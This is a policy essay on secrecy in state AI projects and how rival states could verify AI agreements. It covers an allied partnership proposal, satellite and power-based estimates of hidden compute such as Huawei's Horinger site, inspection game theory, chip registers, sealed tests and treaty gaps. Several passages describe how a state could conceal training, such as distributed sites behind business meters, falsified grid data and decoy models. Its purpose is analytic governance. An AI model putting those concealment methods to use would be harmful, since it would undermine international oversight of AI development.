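Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies, organised somewhat like the programme that built the F-35 fighter. Partners might include Britain, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. They would begin with a pilot project and expand it if it worked. The computers would be in the United States, under American guard.

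He ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project ranks first on five, including safety and legitimacy, but second on security and last on feasibility. The national project ranks first only on security, and he considers it more open to misuse than private companies. These rankings are his own judgements, and he presents them as a contribution to an unsettled debate.

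Belfield's best argument about secrecy is that partners would want information in return for their money. To share the work, the project would have to tell them when a training run was due, how long it would last, and how much computing power and which data it would use. Allies could also object or leave, and they would have some leverage because the Netherlands makes essential chipmaking equipment and Taiwan makes the most advanced chips.

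But the US government would probably still make the final decisions. Belfield suspects that East Asian allies could not easily leave, because they depend on American military protection. Since the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026, allied governments have reason to doubt that Washington would consult them in a crisis. Allied ministers might also learn a lot about the project but be forbidden to tell their parliaments.

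Belfield accepts that secrecy can stifle debate and that it contributed to Cold War panics about the "bomber gap" and "missile gap". He suggests a culture of internal argument like RAND's in the 1950s, strong protection for whistleblowers, and oversight by Congress and the courts. He lists these remedies without developing them, and most depend on institutions that already struggle to check classified AI. Internal debate is useful when officials are honestly mistaken, but it would not stop a leader who had decided to abuse the system.

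Belfield proposes merging the remaining private and national projects into the partnership if it goes well, and chipmakers might eventually sell their best chips only to the partnership. The allies would then have to spot wrongdoing in place of the competitors, so each would need its own engineers inside the project, with access to the models as well as the reports.

### Would the public trust a secret project?

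In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Lawfare, 2025), Chessen, a former American diplomat, and Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, argue that secret, military and centralised development would make people suspicious of AI in general. They warn that this distrust would lead to excessive regulation and slow adoption, so the United States could invent powerful AI and still fail to benefit from it.

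Their example is nuclear power, which by their count has killed only 11 people in the United States in 70 years. They blame its loss of public trust on its association with nuclear weapons and on fear of invisible radiation. The example supports only part of their argument, because civilian power stations were never as secret as bomb factories, and accidents and high building costs also turned people against nuclear power.

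Chessen and Martell would copy the Apollo programme, which was under civilian control and put people on the Moon in public view. As a share of national output, it cost about as much as the Manhattan Project, roughly 0.4% a year, or $100 billion today. An Apollo-style AI programme would pay for education, health care, energy, safety research and approaches to AI that companies neglect. They also hope that a peaceful, scientific programme would be less likely to provoke a military race with China.

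A government running a single project would still keep some secrets to protect expensive models from theft. But it could publish the project's budget, safety rules and most accident reports while keeping the weights secret. Congress could demand the same disclosures from several competing companies without creating a single project.

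## How much can other states learn about a secret AI programme?

Other states can usually estimate how much computing power a large AI programme has. They find it much harder to learn which models it trains, how carefully its staff test them or who uses them. Inspections could fill some of these gaps, but governments fear that inspectors would also learn secrets, and that this harm would outweigh the reassurance. No current agreement on AI requires a state to open its military or intelligence programmes to outsiders.

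### What outsiders can see without permission

Large AI sites are hard to hide because nearly all the electricity they use turns into heat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips researchers use as a unit for comparing AI computers, at about 130 megawatts. A site of that size needs cooling equipment on its roof or beside its walls, where satellites can photograph it. A government could avoid the public grid by generating its own power, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, but it would still have to get rid of the heat.

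Trade records show some chip purchases, including illegal ones. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The research group Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that, in total, between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of computing power were smuggled into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total.

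Foreign analysts can also see which researchers change employers or stop publishing, much as the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed in 1942 that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. Spies and intercepted messages can reveal things that satellites cannot, such as a model's abilities or a project's deadlines. But publishing such findings may expose their source, so governments often cannot use them to convince anyone else.

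### The Horinger estimate

Huawei owns one of China's largest AI data centres, in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, estimates the centre's computing power from satellite images and public documents.

They first used the type, size and number of cooling units on each building to estimate how much heat the units could remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside could use. They left out the northern part of the campus, where the buildings looked nearly identical but had far fewer cooling towers. The four remaining buildings had a combined capacity of 286 megawatts.

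Cottier and Bye then looked for signs that the buildings were in use. One image showed what seemed to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, the tower fans had coloured "ghosts", which meant the fans were turning. They concluded that three of the four buildings were in use.

Finally, they estimated which chips were inside from Huawei's estimated sales, assuming that chips took four months to go from sale to use. They allowed for empty racks by using a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for the area, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). They estimated that the site held about 113,000 Huawei chips, with the computing power of 81,000 H100s. This is about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest AI data centre in the world.

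The estimate is rough, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, but even the top figure would give Horinger only about 12% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Epoch AI also found that the first building was running by June 2025, and it expects the site to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. A rival government would have more than a year's warning of that growth.

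But nobody can tell from a turning fan whether the computers below it are being used to answer customers' questions or to plan a cyberattack. Huawei's documents suggest that the servers suit large models, and the campus probably has many users. Outsiders do not know which models those users train, whether anyone tests the models for dangerous abilities, or who could stop a training run.

Horinger was also easy to find, because officials held a ceremony when construction began and Huawei described the site publicly. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI usually finds sites through company announcements, news reports, databases and social media. A government that wanted to hide a site would try to keep it out of all of these. Intelligence agencies have better satellites and can intercept messages, so they can probably find more, but how much more is secret.

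### Inspections that reveal too much

Inspectors could find out more about a secret programme. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why states seldom agree to inspections. Inspectors must see enough to have a good chance of detecting cheating, but what they see must not help their own government win a war or an arms race against the inspected state. If no inspection meets both conditions, the two states will not make a deal, even one that would leave both better off.

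Coe and Vaynman found this problem in three arms races that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, for example, France wanted inspections to ensure Germany stayed weaker, but Britain resisted them because they would expose its own weaknesses. The most successful agreement of the period limited only battleships and other large warships, which spies could count without inspections. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself.

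An example with invented numbers shows how the problem applies to AI. Suppose two states agree to limit how many AI chips each may own, and avoiding a race is worth 20 points to each. Inspectors who count chips learn where the data centres are, so the inspected state loses 5 points and the deal leaves it 15 points better off. Cheating would gain it another 15 points if undetected, but if inspectors caught it, the deal would end and it would lose the 15 points it had gained from the deal. If a chip count catches cheating 60% of the time, the expected gain from cheating is 6 points (40% of 15) and the expected loss is 9 (60% of 15), so the state is better off complying.

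Suppose the agreement instead bans models that can break into well-defended networks. Inspectors would learn almost nothing about a model's skills by counting chips. If they caught cheating 10% of the time this way, the state could expect to gain 13.5 points by cheating and lose only 1.5. Inspectors with access to the model's weights might catch 90% of violations, but they could also copy the model. If that risk lowered the deal's value to the inspected state by 30 points, the state would be 10 points worse off than with no deal and would refuse.

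Real governments cannot measure these values so neatly, but the example shows why a limit on chips is easier to verify than a limit on abilities. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that the chances of controlling a technology also depend on how easily inspectors can tell military from civilian uses, and on how widely the technology has spread through the economy. This makes AI a hard case, because an army and a bank can use the same chips, and inspectors looking for military work would also see a great deal of private business.

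Improved AI analysis would help inspectors detect violations, but it would also let them infer more secrets from the same data, according to an article in War on the Rocks, a defence website. A state that had accepted power readings might later refuse them because its rival could deduce more from them.

Coe and Vaynman assume in their theory that both governments would want a deal if they could check it safely. A government that expects to win the race may not want one, however good the inspections are.

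### Five ways to check an agreement

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into two tasks, which are checking the computing that a state declares and making sure that it has no other computing hidden. Most of the methods that they and others propose are better at checking declared computing.

A chip register would give every advanced chip a number and record each change of owner. Belfield suggests adding random audits and refusing to sell chips to countries that do not accept international checks. Few companies make the chips and the machines needed to produce them, so a register could cover most new chips. Many stages of production have only one to three suppliers, whereas each type of nuclear equipment under export control has between six and 59. Companies already keep sales records, but no international register exists. One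 would miss chips that smugglers had already moved, and a government could under-report what its own factories made.

Site inspection is the most familiar method, because inspectors have visited nuclear and chemical plants for decades. At a data centre they could count the chips, compare them with the register and check that nobody had tampered with them. No international body has the power to do this for AI. A treaty could let inspectors demand a visit to an undeclared site at short notice, but they would first need a tip about where to go. If the state refused, other states could treat the refusal as a violation.

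Inspectors could use devices that record computation to check what known chips are doing. Security features inside a chip could log its work, separate devices could copy the data passing between chips, and sensors could measure the chips' power use. Inspectors would then rerun part of a declared job on a computer that both sides trust and see whether the results match. They would also compare the electricity needed for all the declared jobs with the power readings. If those jobs accounted for only 70% of the electricity used, inspectors could ask what had used the rest.

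Some of the underlying security features are already common, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around these systems until researchers have done much more work on them. Each side would also have to trust that the other had not put a back door in the chips or devices, and a hidden site would have no devices.

Staff interviews need the least preparation. Scher and Thiergart think that human sources, including interviews and whistleblowers, could be ready in less than a year. Human sources are also the most promising way to find a hidden site, because the builders, electricians and engineers know that it exists. But a loyal team of a few dozen might keep the secret, and both the United States and China punish people who reveal classified work to foreigners. A treaty would have to require governments to let their staff talk, and protect those who did.

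The last method is a test that reveals only an agreed result. The developer would load its model onto a sealed computer that both sides had examined. The computer would run the agreed tests and report only "pass" or "fail", so the inspectors would never see the weights. In the late 1990s the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on similar instruments for nuclear inspections, which would measure the plutonium in a sealed container and show only whether it met an agreed standard.

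In the example above, a sealed test would make the ban on hacking models workable if it caught 90% of violations and the inspected state lost only 5 points. But nobody has yet shown that such a test is secure against a determined government. Inspectors would need proof that the model on the sealed computer was the one the state used. A state could also submit a harmless model and keep a dangerous one at a site the inspectors did not know about.

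### How likely are inspectors to find a hidden site?

Hidden sites are the weak point of nearly every proposal. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that finding them is the first part of verification to fail as dangerous models need less computing power. Smaller sites look more and more like ordinary buildings:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What a satellite could see |
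|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | More than 100 megawatts | Rows of large cooling units, as at Horinger |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | A cooling plant unusually large for the building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. These figures don't account for a government trying to hide a site, for example underground or inside a large factory. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents in that case, although the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. They rely on a single public study for the 10-megawatt limit and accept that intelligence agencies may do better.

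Counting chips gives another estimate. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to leave about a million unaccounted for. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic and estimates that the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing chips if they worked together, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. But the remaining 1.5% of 20.2 million is about 300,000 chips, more than twice as many as Horinger has. *additional research for plan a*, a discussion of the same plan, gives a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project, before allowing for the chance that someone finds it. That scenario is set in a future with many more chips.

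A cheat could also spread training over many small sites, each training its own copy of the model and occasionally exchanging updates with the others. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, finds that this would be risky in the United States. A site with only 16 H100s would use about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 homes, and would run day and night. Few businesses use power that steadily. Among the buildings in one sample that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only 0.8% did.

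Electricity companies have found similar loads before. In the early 2010s thousands of cannabis farms in British Columbia ran on stolen power, and Parshall estimates that each used 20 to 40 kilowatts. The local utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the power its customers' meters recorded, and cut the theft by more than 80%.

A state cheating carefully would hide each site behind the electricity meter of a larger business. Inspectors would then have to visit buildings, but finding one site would be enough to expose the network. If 200 small sites were hidden among 200,000 suitable buildings, about 3,000 random inspections would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the state used fewer, larger sites, there would be fewer to find, but also fewer buildings that could hide them. Parshall calculates that training a very large model in two years would take about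 20,000 H100s. Only about fifty American industrial sites use enough power to hide that many in one place.

In many of Parshall's scenarios, inspectors would need to carry out about as many inspections as the US workplace safety regulator, roughly 30,000 a year, to have a 95% chance of finding a covert network. This assumes that inspectors can see grid data, that every known data centre is already under a treaty, and that the network's operator does not generate its own power. Parshall is mainly concerned with private groups, but a government that controls its electricity companies could give inspectors false grid data.

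The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to advanced AI development, also thinks a distributed operation would be "highly unlikely" to stay secret. Its paper *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* describes how several detection methods would work together. MIRI has an interest in showing that a halt could work, but its argument that small private operations would probably be discovered is plausible. The argument is weaker for a large state project, since the state could protect the site, silence its staff and alter the records. No one has published an estimate of the chance that the United States would find a secret Chinese government site, or that China would find an American one.

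### Nuclear inspectors and a treaty without any

Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and let the IAEA check it. Inspectors measure the material, seal containers and install cameras. They aim for about a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025).

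That figure applies best to material at sites the inspectors know about. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq accepted IAEA inspections while secretly trying to enrich uranium elsewhere, sometimes close to the buildings that inspectors visited. In 1997 the IAEA adopted an additional agreement that lets inspectors visit more places and take samples from surfaces and soil. Tiny particles of uranium in those samples can reveal work that a government has tried to clean up. Training an AI model leaves no such particles, so AI inspectors would depend more on evidence from chips, power and people.

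The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. Members can ask each other for explanations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto. After the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak, American officials had no right to visit the laboratory. Since 1987 members have also promised to exchange yearly reports on their laboratories, but many do not send them.

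Negotiators spent years on an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2001 the United States rejected their draft, arguing that inspections would put military and commercial secrets at risk without catching determined cheats. Biological research is hard to inspect because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon, and AI has the same dual-use problem.

A nuclear-style agency could monitor advanced chips because, as with plutonium, few factories can make them and inspectors can count them. It would struggle to control a model that had already leaked, because anyone with a copy of the weights can make more, as with bacteria. Belfield proposes building such an agency gradually from the national institutes that test AI, starting with shared tests and later trying out data centre audits.

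The nuclear comparison also makes inspection of the two largest AI programmes seem more likely than it is. The IAEA mostly checks countries that have given up nuclear weapons. The United States and China are recognised nuclear powers, and they decide which of their civilian sites to offer for inspection. An AI agreement between them would require each to accept checks on something it was still trying to build.

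### What states have agreed so far

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, is the first binding international treaty on AI. Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States signed it that year. The convention requires members to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. But Article 3 excludes national defence entirely and lets members exempt activities that protect their national security interests. Security work must still respect international law, but members do not have to report on it under the convention. A member could therefore keep a military model secret from the other members without breaching the treaty.

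On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to warn each other about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines and no common limit on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic did sign, so other signatories might hear about an accident at an American company, but they have no similar promise from the Pentagon.

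Twelve days later, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting at the UN in Geneva agreed to begin drafting rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to write a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had wanted a slower route to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also opposes binding rules. Even a strict ban would be hard to verify, because a software change can allow a drone that waits for a human decision to act without one.

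National AI institutes have made more practical progress. Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and others formed a network in 2024 and have tested some models together. That year the British and American institutes jointly examined models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release, and they later examined China's Kimi K3 together. Joint testing lets governments compare methods and see whether they get the same results. But the institutes test models that a developer has shared or published. Neither Britain nor the United States has to submit its own classified models for testing, and China was not a founding member of the network.

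### Does it help to keep rivals guessing?

Some secrecy may make a programme safer from attack. A government planning to bomb or hack a rival's project needs to know where the computers are, how the rival protects them and whether copies of the weights exist elsewhere. If it cannot find out, it may decide that an attack would start a war without stopping the project. A state that is behind may also want to hide its weakness. South Korea's vagueness about which great power it will side with protects trade and alliances more than computers.

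In the 1990s, Saddam Hussein's government obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections in Iraq. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so because it feared the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow it, not because it still had weapons to hide. This fear was reasonable, given American efforts to remove Saddam.

But because of the obstruction, inspectors could never convince the world that Iraq had ended its weapons programmes. American leaders assumed it had not, and in 2003 the United States invaded and overthrew the regime. Uncertainty about the weapons had made it harder to plan against the regime from inside, but it also helped cause the invasion.

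Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, consider a world in which governments hold back because each threatens to sabotage any rival that gets too far ahead. They doubt this would be stable unless rivals could see much of each other's progress. A government that could not see a rival's progress might assume the worst and strike a project that was not dangerous, or speed up its own. Security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models but weak enough for other states to watch and, if necessary, interfere. Barnett and Scher work for MIRI and prefer an international halt, but their point about visibility also applies to governments that want to keep building.

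The argument for ambiguity is strongest for details that would help an attacker, such as the location of backup weights or the layout of a site's defences. It is much weaker for a project's safety rules, serious accidents or a decision to pause. A government could announce that it had stopped a large training run and let inspectors read the site's power meters without showing them the model. Rivals could then check that the computers there were idle, but the government might still be training a model at a site they had not found.
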